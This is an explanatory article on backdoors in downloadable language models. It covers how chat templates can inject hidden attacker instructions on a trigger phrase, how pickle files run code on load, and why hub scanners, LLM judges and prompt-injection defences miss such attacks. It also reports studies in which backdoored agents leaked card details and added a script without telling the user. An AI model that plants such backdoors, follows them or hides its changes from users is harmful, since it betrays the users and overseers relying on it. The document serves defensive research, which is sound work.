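# Can model-hub scanning and LLM judges catch backdoors in language models?

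## How a downloadable model is packaged, and where a backdoor can sit

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Most people get such models from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish and download AI models; Hugging Face is the largest. Because anyone can publish there, somebody can take a good model, tamper with it and upload the result under a plausible name. The tampering can add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, while the model otherwise acts normally.

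Two automated checks could in principle catch a backdoor before it harms anyone. A hub scanner is a program that the hub runs on uploaded files, mostly to find malware and unsafe code. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses text, here for signs of malicious behaviour in another model's instructions or answers. What each check can detect depends on which part of the downloaded package it reads.

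### From the developer to the user

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, described trying a new open-weight model from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 125 billion parameters, which would fill about 250 gigabytes at the common two bytes each. Willison ran it on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, using files of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes. The files came from Unsloth, a company that converts other developers' models, rather than directly from Qwen.

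Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, puts the reduction in size at 50 to 75 percent. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation, people quantize large models so that they fit on local machines. Developers mostly publish full-precision weights and leave the conversion to others. As a result, the files people run come largely from community members, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*.

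The usual product of a conversion is a GGUF file, a single-file format for running models locally. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, and the format made up about 89.5 percent of the quantized models there. (Fogel works at Pillar Security, which sells a product for detecting malicious GGUF files. That is a reason to read the company's adjectives with some care, though not a reason to doubt the counts.)

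Downloading and running a model takes almost no effort. Hugging Face's *Use Ollama with any GGUF Model on Hugging Face Hub* gives a one-line command that downloads and starts a copy of Meta's Llama 3.2, converted by a community member called bartowski. Ollama, the program that runs it, selects a chat template automatically. LM Studio, another popular program for running local models, also loaded embedded templates without asking the user when Fogel examined it in 2025, and its model-browsing screen did not display them. Few users inspect anything. They rely on the converter's name and the download count, assuming that thousands of other users would have noticed a problem, but those users would not notice a backdoor that stays inactive for nearly everyone.

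### What the package contains

GGUF is designed to hold everything needed to run a model in a single file, according to the format's specification, reproduced in Debian's *gguf.md*. The file opens with a short header that identifies the format and gives the number of entries to follow. The metadata comes next, as a list of named values: the model's architecture, the settings of the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), and usually the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The weights come last and make up nearly all of the file's size.

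Other packages spread the same contents over several files. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a 2026 post by NobodyWho, which makes a library for local models, contrasts GGUF with the typical Hugging Face repository, where the weights are stored alongside many separate configuration files. Some repositories also include Python code that the user's machine must run to load an unusual model.

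Optional fields in a GGUF file's metadata record who quantized the model, which model it derives from and where the original is hosted. The person making the file fills in these text fields or leaves them empty, and Fogel and colleagues note that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any other cryptographic link to their source. A copy whose template differs from the developer's can therefore carry the same provenance details as a faithful copy. According to the notice in *Chat Template Editor*, an online tool for viewing and testing templates, Hugging Face's interface returns the template of one arbitrary GGUF file in a repository, so the hub's web page may not show the template in the file that a user downloads.

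### What an ordinary chat template does

A language model continues a sequence of text and has no built-in notion of a conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that developers turn one into a chatbot by training it on conversations written in a fixed format, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn starts or stops. The model then needs its input in that format. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. A model is therefore distributed with a chat template, which puts conversations into the format it was trained on.

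In an example from the same guide, the user asks, "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the assistant answers, "The sun." The application holds this conversation as a list of two entries, each with a role (user or assistant) and content (the words). Zephyr's template turns the list into one string that contains, in order, a marker for the user's turn, the question, an end marker, a marker for the assistant's turn, the answer, and another end marker. The template adds all four markers, and a chat window does not normally show them. When the user sends the next message, the template can also add a marker that opens a new assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

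So far the template has in effect added only punctuation, but many templates also add sentences. Given the same two messages, the Qwen 2.5 template would first write a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and that models are trained to treat as having authority. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the prompt reads: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The person asking about the moon doesn't know the prompt is there. Hugging Face calls such defaults "pretty common", since they help a model answer when someone asks what it is.

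According to Qwen's documentation, Qwen 3 dropped the default prompt. But the official Qwen 3.8 template adds other hidden text, by default inserting an instruction about effort into the system prompt. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* (Guigand, Calderon-Perez et al., 2026) quotes this instruction, which begins by asking the model to "think carefully through the task, validate key assumptions". The reasoning-effort setting that users see is therefore partly a paragraph of English, as a commenter on Qwen's model page worked out.

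Most templates use Jinja2, a templating language with loops, conditions and variables. Templates can be long, and the one that ships with Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines, many of which handle tools, images and reasoning. NobodyWho notes that this template must run again every time someone adds a message.

Third parties also often rewrite templates for good reasons. Unsloth's quantized copy of Qwen 3.8 ships with a changed template, according to *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* (nrrso, 2026). One change lets the model accept a kind of message that coding tools send and the official template does not support. *Qwen Sharp Chat Templates* openly appends its own system prompt, meant to make the answers terser. The template by Guigand and colleagues searches the user's message for documented tags that let the user change the reasoning instruction in the system prompt. When it finds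 one, it makes the change and deletes the tag.

Like a template backdoor, though, that last mechanism is a program that searches the user's message for a particular string and quietly alters the model's instructions when it finds it. The two differ in the content of the added instruction and in whether the user knows about it, and a check of the program's structure alone can't detect either difference.

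### Three places for malicious content

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor attack much as above, as one that makes the model show the attacker's chosen behaviour only when a predefined trigger appears in the input. The trigger is the condition that activates the backdoor, and the payload is the resulting behaviour. A model package can contain malicious code, weights or instructions, but only the weights and instructions produce a backdoor in this sense.

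A model file can contain malicious code that runs as soon as a program opens it and, for example, copies the user's saved passwords to a stranger's server. The model doesn't have to generate any text for this to happen. Some older model formats make this possible because they rely on pickle, a Python storage method that can execute commands while it reads a file. Hub scanners were developed in response to this danger. GGUF does not use pickle, but a GGUF file can still carry malicious code in its chat template, which is itself a program. In 2024 Patrick Peng found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, executed templates without a sandbox, so a hostile template could run arbitrary code on the host computer. An update to the library fixed the flaw.

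A weight backdoor needs no such code. Suppose someone publishes a model for sorting film reviews that labels every review containing one rare, meaningless word as positive. The attacker can create this backdoor by training the model further on a mixture of clean examples and triggered examples, which contain the rare word. In the formula that Wang and colleagues give, the training searches for weights that minimise the average error on clean examples with their correct answers plus the average error on triggered examples with the attacker's answers. A low error on the clean examples means the model passes normal tests, and a low error on the triggered examples means the backdoor works. The resulting file is full of numbers, like any other model file, and the rule does not appear in it as text.

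(Weights can also serve as a mere hiding place. Fogel and colleagues cite work on concealing malware in the least significant bits of a model's parameters. The model's behaviour does not change, so this belongs with malicious code and is not a weight backdoor.)

In the remaining case, an attacker leaves the developer's weights unchanged and adds a sentence to the chat template telling the model to recommend one company's product whenever the user raises a certain subject. The subject is the trigger and the recommendation is the payload. This is an instruction-level backdoor because it is text that the model follows, and it is also a template backdoor because it sits in the chat template. The template only tests a condition and adds text to the prompt, which any template may do, and the harm comes from the model following that text. Fogel and colleagues got backdoors of this type to work in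 eighteen models without changing any weights.

The same part of a model file can therefore hold different kinds of malicious content. Peng's attack and the biased recommendation both sit in the chat template. Peng's attack used the template to attack the computer, which better sandboxing prevents. Even a perfect sandbox would not stop the biased recommendation, because it steers the model through text that the template renders normally.

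### What the two checks read

A hub scanner examines the uploaded files before anyone runs the model. This works well for malicious code, which has to be in a file in some form. An instruction-level backdoor is also in a file, but a scanner could find it only if it were built to read templates and flag certain sentences based on their meaning.

"LLM-as-a-judge" can refer to two procedures. In instruction screening, the judge checks whether the template or system prompt is malicious. In output screening, it checks whether the model's answers or actions are malicious. The abstract of *BadTemplate* reports that "LLM-as-a-judge proves largely ineffective", but this result is about instruction screening, because the judge that Wang and colleagues tested read chat templates. It doesn't show how well a judge would do at screening the model's answers.

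A third use of judges is to measure how often an attack works, rather than to defend against it. In an experiment by Fogel and colleagues, the payload was a web address that the model should slip into its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the outputs to count how often the attack succeeded. A researcher who planted the payload can tell the judge what to look for, but a defender usually cannot.

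Instruction screening can catch a template backdoor even if it never fires, because the condition and the payload are both in the text. It cannot catch a backdoor in the weights, where there is no text to read. Output screening can in principle catch either type, but only when the trigger is present, because the answers to all other messages are normal. Even a triggered answer may look innocent. In one test by Fogel and colleagues, the backdoored template told the model to give plausible wrong answers, and the model said that Nikola Tesla came to the United States in 1881 instead of 1884. A judge would need to know the correct date to catch the error in the answer, but could catch the backdoor in the template just by understanding the instruction to mislead.

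### How to measure a check

Suppose a hub receives 1,000 models, of which 20 contain a backdoor and 980 are harmless. A check flags 15 of the 20 backdoored models and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

- The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that the check catches: 15 out of 20, or 75 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of malicious items that it misses: 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. The two always add up to 100.
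- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 49 out of 980, or 5 percent.

Even with a false positive rate of only 5 percent, 49 of the check's 64 alarms are false, because harmless models so heavily outnumber malicious ones. If malicious uploads were rarer still, as they presumably are on a real hub, an even larger share of the alarms would be false. The true positive rate means almost nothing on its own, since a check that flags every upload scores 100 percent.

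The meaning of a detection rate also depends on which items are counted. Hub scanners and instruction screening check files, templates or prompts, while output screening checks answers or actions. A judge that catches 75 percent of malicious answers may catch nearly all backdoored models if each gives many such answers, or hardly any if nobody happens to use the triggers.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If someone sends one of the five missed models 200 messages containing its trigger, and the model carries out the payload 180 times, the attack success rate is 90 percent. This rate needs to be compared with runs where the backdoor is inactive, because models sometimes do the unwanted thing unprompted. In one agent test by Fogel and colleagues, a model chose the attacker's tool in 33.5 percent of runs with the backdoor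 triggered and 17.2 percent of ordinary runs. Attack success rate measures how well the backdoor works, so a high rate is no evidence that a check will miss it. A template that states its purpose in plain English could succeed on every triggered message and still be the easiest one for a judge to flag.

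## Backdoors written as instructions

A sentence like the planted product recommendation is an instruction-level backdoor for three reasons. Someone other than the user has put it where the model treats it as coming from whoever runs the system, usually in the system prompt. It takes effect only when a particular condition is met, and the model's weights remain as the developer published them.

Either the template or the model can check the condition. The two designs look alike to a user but fail in different ways. The template can search the user's message for a phrase and add the instruction only when it finds that phrase. Alternatively, every prompt can include the instruction with the condition written into it, and the model has to determine whether the condition holds.

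### How it differs from other attacks

To put the same behaviour into the weights, an attacker needs training data, computing time and a separate training run for each new task, whereas changing an instruction only requires editing a sentence. The two kinds of backdoor can be hard to tell apart in use. Fogel and colleagues cite Virtual Prompt Injection, a technique that trains a model to respond to a trigger as if the attacker's text came before the user's message. Deleting the attacker's sentence removes an instruction-level backdoor but not one trained into the weights.

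Peng's code attack harms the host computer when a program loads the model. Patching the flaw it exploits does not stop a template backdoor, which works through the text of each conversation.

Prompt injection is more similar to a template backdoor. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and one message contains a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attacker's text arrives while the system is running, as part of the material the model is meant to work on, and the attack succeeds only if the model treats it as an instruction. In a template backdoor, the template puts the attacker's text in the system prompt, where instructions belong. The user's message contains only the trigger, which may be an ordinary phrase, so a filter on incoming messages and documents has nothing suspicious to find. The backdoor also persists across conversations and restarts, and every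 copy of the file contains it.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless class their own template attack as prompt injection, in the broad sense of any attack that embeds malicious instructions in a model's input. What sets theirs apart, in their account, is that it reaches the system prompt, which takes priority over the user's message and persists across sessions. Either label will do, as long as nobody infers from it that the defences against ordinary injection carry over. (Mostly they don't, as the tests on agents show.)

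### From customized assistants to downloadable files

Backdoors written as instructions predate their use in chat templates. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions in ordinary language, and they have built more than three million. Users cannot see a GPT's instructions, which protects the builder's work. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined how a dishonest builder could exploit that secrecy. They described their work as the first instruction backdoor attack.

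In one scenario, a company connects a customized assistant built by someone else to its own software, for instance to filter spam. The underlying model comes from a reputable vendor and has not been tampered with, but the builder's instructions include an extra rule that assigns a fixed label to any text containing a trigger. The builder can then send a message with the trigger and know how the filter will label it.

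Zhang and colleagues tried three types of trigger: a particular word, a sentence structure (opening with a subordinate clause) and a topic. A topic trigger works without anyone tampering with the input. For example, the model labels every news item about world affairs as negative in tone, regardless of its content.

They tested these on six models with five standard text-classification datasets. On spam detection, the word trigger worked every time on all six models. The sentence-structure trigger did worse. It worked only 38 to 59 percent of the time when Llama 2 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, though random guessing would have picked the attacker's label only 7 percent of the time. Topic triggers worked almost every time on the same entries. But when the trigger was a text message being legitimate, they worked only about 50 percent of the time on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which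 is about what guessing between two labels would give. This trigger works only if the model can recognise a legitimate message, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the models' trouble with spam detection itself.

The attack also worked outside these classification tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the published instructions of a real writing assistant from OpenAI's GPT Store and added a rule to refuse any request containing the trigger. The assistant refused 85 percent of triggered requests, while its score for summarising other texts fell only from 0.374 to 0.372. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, found that a plain word-trigger instruction of the 2024 type still averaged about 97 and 95 percent success on two coding tasks across GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large, with lower rates for code generation.

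In July 2025 Fogel applied the idea to a file that people download. The demonstration used Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that needs a special template to call functions, so an unusual template would not surprise anyone. The altered copy answered general questions and told jokes as usual, but when a user asked for a web page, the template added an instruction that made the model put a malicious script in the page.

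That proof of concept used a single model, which, as Fogel (2026) wrote in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, establishes a mechanism without showing whether it generalizes. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, therefore joined with a group at Fujitsu Research of Europe, and in February 2026 they released the first version of their study, which covered eighteen models. A later revision added the tests on agents. *BadTemplate*, by Wang and colleagues, also appeared in February. Three of its five authors had worked on the 2024 paper, and it reuses that paper's five datasets and basic rule but puts the rule in the template of a downloadable model.

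### Why an untriggered backdoor leaves no trace in behaviour

Fogel and colleagues define their altered template mathematically. Let *m* be the conversation so far and *T*(*m*) the prompt that the original template makes from it. Let *τ* be the trigger phrase and *π* the attacker's instruction. The altered template *T′* then works as follows:

- If the user's latest message contains *τ*, then *T′*(*m*) is *T*(*m*) with *π* inserted at the front, as part of the system context.
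- Otherwise, *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*).

The search for the trigger ignores capitalization. The inserted instruction comes before any system prompt that the person running the model wrote.

The second line keeps the backdoor dormant when the trigger is absent. A model's answer depends on its weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. The attacker has not changed the weights, and without the trigger the prompt is exactly the same string as before. The model must therefore give every possible answer with the same probability as before, and if the sampling is not random, it must give the same answer word for word. No number of test questions can reveal the backdoor unless at least one contains the trigger.

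A weight backdoor offers no such guarantee, because training changes the numbers that the model uses for every input, clean ones included.

The guarantee covers the prompt, though, not the template file. Anyone who reads the altered template can see the extra branch, which is fewer than ten lines long in Fogel and colleagues' version. The definition also depends only on the latest user message. If the trigger was in an earlier message, the template produces a normal prompt again, but the conversation it works from may include a compromised answer.

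### Eighteen models under four conditions

To isolate the backdoor's effect, Fogel and colleagues ran each model with the clean template and with the altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase. The clean template with the phrase shows whether the phrase alone changes the answers, and the altered template without it tests whether the backdoor stays dormant. Only the altered template with the phrase should produce the payload.

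The eighteen models came from seven families and ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model got 500 inputs per condition for each of two payloads, about 72,000 runs in all. The triggers were everyday requests, one for precision and one for references, that a user might make without prompting from the attacker.

The first payload told the model to give false but believable answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6 percent with the clean template and no trigger to 14.8 percent with the altered template and the trigger. Accuracy changed little with only the trigger or only the altered template, and the larger of these two changes in each model family averaged 1.7 percentage points. The largest Llama model tested, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 97.2 percent to 0.2 percent when the altered template and trigger were combined.

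Under the definition, the clean and altered templates should give the same results when the trigger is absent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.960 with one template and 0.958 with the other, a difference of one question. If the two prompts were identical, some variation between the runs other than the backdoor must have caused this difference.

The second payload told the model to include a web address of the attacker's choosing. Here the 500 inputs split into 200 for an address in plain view, 200 for one inside a comment that a browser would not display, and 100 for one in encoded form. The average success rates were 0.90, 0.81 and 0.67. No model produced the address even once in the other three conditions, so these rates owe nothing to chance. (In the February announcement Fogel gave success rates above 90 percent. In the revised paper, only the visible form averages that much.)

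Individual models varied widely around these averages. Nine models included the visible address every time, while Llama-3.2-1B included it 39 percent of the time. The rate for the encoded address was 80 percent for Llama-3.2-1B and 0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

Fogel and colleagues also repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load a model file and run it. Success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. A small difference is expected because every engine has to run the template before it gives the model any input, so they all pass on the same altered prompt.

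### Agents, and defences built for prompt injection

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or making payments, so a backdoor in an agent can do more than produce bad text. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two existing benchmarks for attacks on agents.

The first, AgentDojo, gives an agent ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and a program checks whether the agent also carried out an attacker's goal. The attacker's text is normally in the emails and web pages the agent reads, but Fogel and colleagues put it in the template. In the second, Agent Security Bench, the attacker wants the agent to choose a particular malicious tool.

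| Model | AgentDojo, triggered | Agent Security Bench, triggered | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 83.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 33.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 15.8% | 7.0% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8 percent. The agents' success at their legitimate tasks varied more. For Qwen3-8B, it was 58.2 percent with the clean template and 50.8 percent with the dormant backdoor. Fogel and colleagues attribute this drop to variation between runs. That fits the definition, but it also means that differences of a few points in the agent tests deserve little weight.

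The backdoor did badly on Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Fogel and colleagues read the failed runs and found that in about 46 percent, the reasoning skipped the planted instruction and covered only the user's task. In another 28 percent, the model reached its output limit before it finished reasoning. In 15 percent, it tried to carry out the attack but got the target account number wrong. The model rarely refused outright, and they conclude that the attack's low success rate is an accident of how the model works and "not a safety property".

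They may be right, but the comparison was uneven because Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B received a payload with the details of the tool call already filled in, and Qwen3-8B did not. Fogel and colleagues expect that giving Qwen3-8B the same help would close much of the gap, but they did not test this.

The benchmarks come with defences against prompt injection, and most of them made little difference. AgentDojo's defence marks outside content so that the model will treat it as data, but the payload was never in that content, and the defence had no measurable effect. On Agent Security Bench, putting separators around untrusted text lowered the rate for Mistral-8B from 83.0 percent to 78.7 percent, and repeating the user's task after the text lowered it to 82.0 percent. A cautionary instruction lowered it to 36.2 percent, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

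Fogel and colleagues call the payload "architecturally unreachable by input-level defenses". This is correct for filters that inspect incoming material, but too strong for defences that add a counter-instruction, because the model reads the counter-instruction together with the payload and may follow either. Zhang and colleagues had already tried a similar defence in 2024, adding a line before each input to tell the model to ignore the special rule. The attack's success rate fell in most cases, but in one test with GPT-3.5 it fell only from 99.8 to 98.5 percent.

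Two further demonstrations used popular open-source agents without modification. In one, Fogel and colleagues had a web-browsing agent buy two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the (fake) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing. The trigger was wording on the payment form, so the user didn't have to type any particular phrase, which goes slightly beyond the formal definition. In the other, a developer's routine request made a coding agent add an outside script to a web application, and the agent didn't mention the script when it explained its changes. These samples are small, and they mainly show that the mechanism still works inside a complete application.

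### BadTemplate's successes and failures

The template in *BadTemplate* adds the attacker's rule to the system prompt in every conversation and relies on the model, rather than the template's own code, to detect the trigger. Wang and colleagues placed the trigger, either a short meaningless word or a short sentence, at the start of the text to be classified. The payload was a fixed label.

The tests used equal numbers of texts from every class, so some texts already belonged under the attacker's label. With six classes of Amazon product reviews, the baseline attack success rate is therefore 16.67 percent, the rate for a model that ignores the backdoor and sorts every review correctly. The table gives the attack success rate on six open models in whole percentages, for the word first and then for the sentence.

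| Model | Film reviews | Spam | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline* | *50* | *50* | *25* | *7* | *17* |
| Llama-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 61 | 36 / 13 |
| Deepseek-7B | 95 / 90 | 96 / 81 | 72 / 96 | 73 / 83 | 79 / 70 |
| Llama-8B | 89 / 86 | 99 / 71 | 77 / 95 | 35 / 57 | 46 / 32 |
| Yi-34B | 100 / 94 | 74 / 79 | 78 / 95 | 57 / 34 | 47 / 73 |
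| Mistral-Small | 100 / 99 | 100 / 57 | 49 / 74 | 34 / 74 | 17 / 6 |
| Phi-3.5 | 47 / 77 | 65 / 55 | 79 / 80 | 55 / 29 | 31 / 21 |

The abstract's "up to a 100% attack success rate" is accurate but reflects the best results. On Amazon reviews, Llama-70B reached 35.58 percent with the word trigger and 13.25 percent with the sentence trigger. The latter is below the baseline, so the rule had no visible effect. For Mistral-Small, neither trigger beat the baseline.

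Wang and colleagues suspect that the weaker results arise because models struggle to understand longer texts and follow the rule. The Amazon reviews are the longest texts, averaging 92 words against 20 for the film reviews. But Llama-70B classified about 87 percent of the Amazon reviews correctly, so it evidently understood them and may have missed the trigger instead. Zhang and colleagues had seen low success rates on the same reviews with the model Mixtral. When they moved the trigger word from the start of the review to the end, success rose from 48.6 to 68.4 percent. Fogel and colleagues' design cannot fail this way, because a program finds the trigger however long the message is.

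Leaving the check to the model also means the backdoor may not stay dormant. The attacker's rule is in every prompt, so untriggered prompts are no longer identical to clean ones, and only measurement can show whether the model still behaves normally without the trigger. Usually it did, to within a few points. But with the word-trigger rule in place, Mistral-Small's accuracy on untriggered spam messages fell from 77.25 to 51.75 percent, barely better than chance. The model also gave the attacker's label to nearly all triggered messages, so it may have been applying the rule whether or not the trigger was present. Yi-34B's accuracy at detecting spam instead rose from 82.5 to 90.25 percent.

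Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which they class as closed models. Outsiders can't alter a closed model's template, so the researchers wrote the rule into the system prompt by hand. Success rates ranged from 91 to 100 percent across all five datasets, including Amazon. These runs show how well such models follow a planted rule, but they don't show that anyone could plant one in them through a model hub.

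### Are models that follow instructions better easier to exploit?

All three research groups have suggested that models that are better at following instructions are more exploitable. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, and the attacker's text sits in the system prompt. When Wang and colleagues moved the same rule from the system prompt to the user's message on Llama-70B, it worked less well on all five datasets. A model that ignored system prompts would be immune to the attack but of little use. The attack therefore needs some instruction following, but whether better instruction following makes a model more exploitable is a separate, empirical question.

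A good deal of evidence suggests that more capable models follow backdoor instructions more reliably. In 2024 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an instruction to refuse summary requests containing a trigger worked every time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, but only 27.5 to 62.5 percent of the time on three smaller open models. Wang and colleagues got their most uniform results from closed models. In the false-answer test by Fogel and colleagues, larger models within a family gave fewer correct answers once triggered. Qwen 2.5's accuracy was 17.2 percent at 3 billion parameters, 9.8 percent at 7 billion and 2.0 percent at 72 billion. The Llama and Gemma families show the same pattern.

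However, larger models are better at nearly everything. A model has to understand a question and think of an answer close to the correct one to give a believable wrong answer, and it has to recognise spam to apply a rule about it. None of these comparisons holds such abilities fixed while varying how well the model follows instructions.

There are also counterexamples. Deepseek-7B was far easier to exploit on Amazon reviews than Llama-70B, which is ten times its size and much better at the underlying task. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on the same data, Mixtral was less susceptible to the word trigger than the smaller Mistral-7B. When the template included an instruction to give false answers, Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 17.2 percent for Qwen2.5-3B, from the previous generation.

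Qwen3-4B's results are especially hard to reconcile with the claim. The model included the attacker's visible web address in every triggered run, but it mostly did not follow the planted instruction when that instruction was to mislead. Its training may have made it less likely to give false answers, or its reasoning may have kept returning to the correct answer; Fogel and colleagues do not say. Either way, a single scale of instruction following would not predict both results.

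Fogel and colleagues support the claim with scores from SORRY-Bench, reporting that models with high scores also had high attack success rates. But SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, which is at best an indirect measure of how well they follow instructions in general. The researchers state the link confidently in their discussion section and predict that more capable models will amplify the risk, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. A better test would give the same payloads to one model at several stages of its instruction training.

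## What model-hub scanners inspect

A template backdoor is distributed inside a file, and Hugging Face runs several scanners on that file soon after upload. In July 2026, its documentation menu listed *Malware Scanning* alongside pickle scanning, secrets scanning, and scanners from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, announced in October of that year that its results would also appear on the site.

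Five of the six scans are relevant to malicious models. The exception is secrets scanning, which looks for passwords and keys that uploaders have accidentally left in their files.

| Check | What it reads | What counts as a hit | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV (malware scanning) | Every file, after each change to the repository | A match with known malware or, in newer versions, risky code in pickle files | A badge on the file and a warning message |
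| Pickle import scan | Pickle files | An import that looks suspicious | A list of the file's imports, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories | Any means of running arbitrary code, whatever its purpose | An alert and a link to a report |
| JFrog | Model files | Embedded code that looks malicious on closer analysis | The scan result |
| VirusTotal | Model files, datasets and related files | A detection by VirusTotal | The result and a link to the full report |

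### What a hit means, and what it does

ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program developed by Cisco. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* still says that ClamAV "doesn't cover pickle exploits", but Cisco has announced an update that detects them in common model formats. A missing badge doesn't show that a file passed, because, according to Hugging Face, the file may be waiting for its scan or the scan may have ended in an error.

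Protect AI and JFrog use different criteria for flagging code in model files. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* treats arbitrary code execution as unsafe "regardless of intent", since attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog notes that code inside model files is not always malicious, and its scanner parses any code it finds and analyses it for signs of malicious use, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. In its own publicity, JFrog says that this eliminates 96 percent of the false positives from the other scanners on Hugging Face, and it reports finding 25 malicious models that nobody had flagged before.

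The totals depend on the choice of policy. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. A scanner that ignores intent will report many harmless models, so this is not a count of malicious ones. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that the hub marks some models as dangerous that are not malicious and fails to mark some that are.

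Nothing in Hugging Face's documentation suggests that flagging a file blocks its download. According to the malware page, the owner should remove the suspicious file, after which the repository will "appear back as safe". *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about events in 2024, reports that Hugging Face mostly flags problems and leaves the model up, and users download at their own risk.

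The warnings also depend on someone looking at the page. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes them as a little tag next to the file. In 2024 Protect AI pointed out that programs that download and load a flagged model get no warning. Ollama's one-line command fetches models this way. Protect AI offers automatic blocking, but only to its paying customers.

Hugging Face also disables repositories by hand, sometimes only after many people have downloaded them. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached first place on the site's trending list and drew about 244,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). It contained a program that steals information from Windows computers. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

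*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five hubs and found documented scanning only on Hugging Face. Kaggle relies mainly on the isolation of its online notebooks, which doesn't protect someone who downloads the model. PyTorch Hub fetches a repository from GitHub and runs its loading code without any check. Attackers can also publish the same model on several hubs. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that one account that uploaded malicious templates to Hugging Face also had a copy on Ollama's hub.

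### How a pickle file runs code

Most of this machinery exists because of pickle. A pickle file does not describe the saved object. It contains a list of instructions for rebuilding it, and the program that opens the file carries them out in order, keeping intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the top item first. For a model's weights, the process goes roughly like this:

1. An import instruction names a function in a Python library, such as one that rebuilds an array of numbers, and puts that function on the stack.
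2. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the size of the array.
3. An instruction called REDUCE takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.
4. After many rounds of this, a STOP instruction ends the process, and the object on top of the stack is the finished model.

The first step is dangerous because it accepts almost any function that Python can import, including functions that run commands on the computer. If the file names one of these, REDUCE runs the attacker's command when the user opens the model. An attacker can't define a new function inside the pickle, but can use a built-in Python function that runs any text as code. Hugging Face's documentation gives a harmless example in which a doctored file prints a taunt when opened, then loads the original data normally.

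A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without executing them. Hugging Face uses a tool from Python's standard library to list every import in the file, then compares the names with lists of safe and unsafe functions. This works because a pickle has to import a dangerous function before calling it, so the function's name normally appears in the file. Hugging Face says the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis.

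However, a function's name alone often doesn't show whether its use is malicious. Python's getattr function looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it as one step toward running a command, but many ordinary image-recognition models also use it when they load. A scanner that only compares names can't tell these uses apart.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts GGUF in the same class of data-only formats. That description fits the weights in a GGUF file well, but it fits the chat template less well because the template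 is itself a program.

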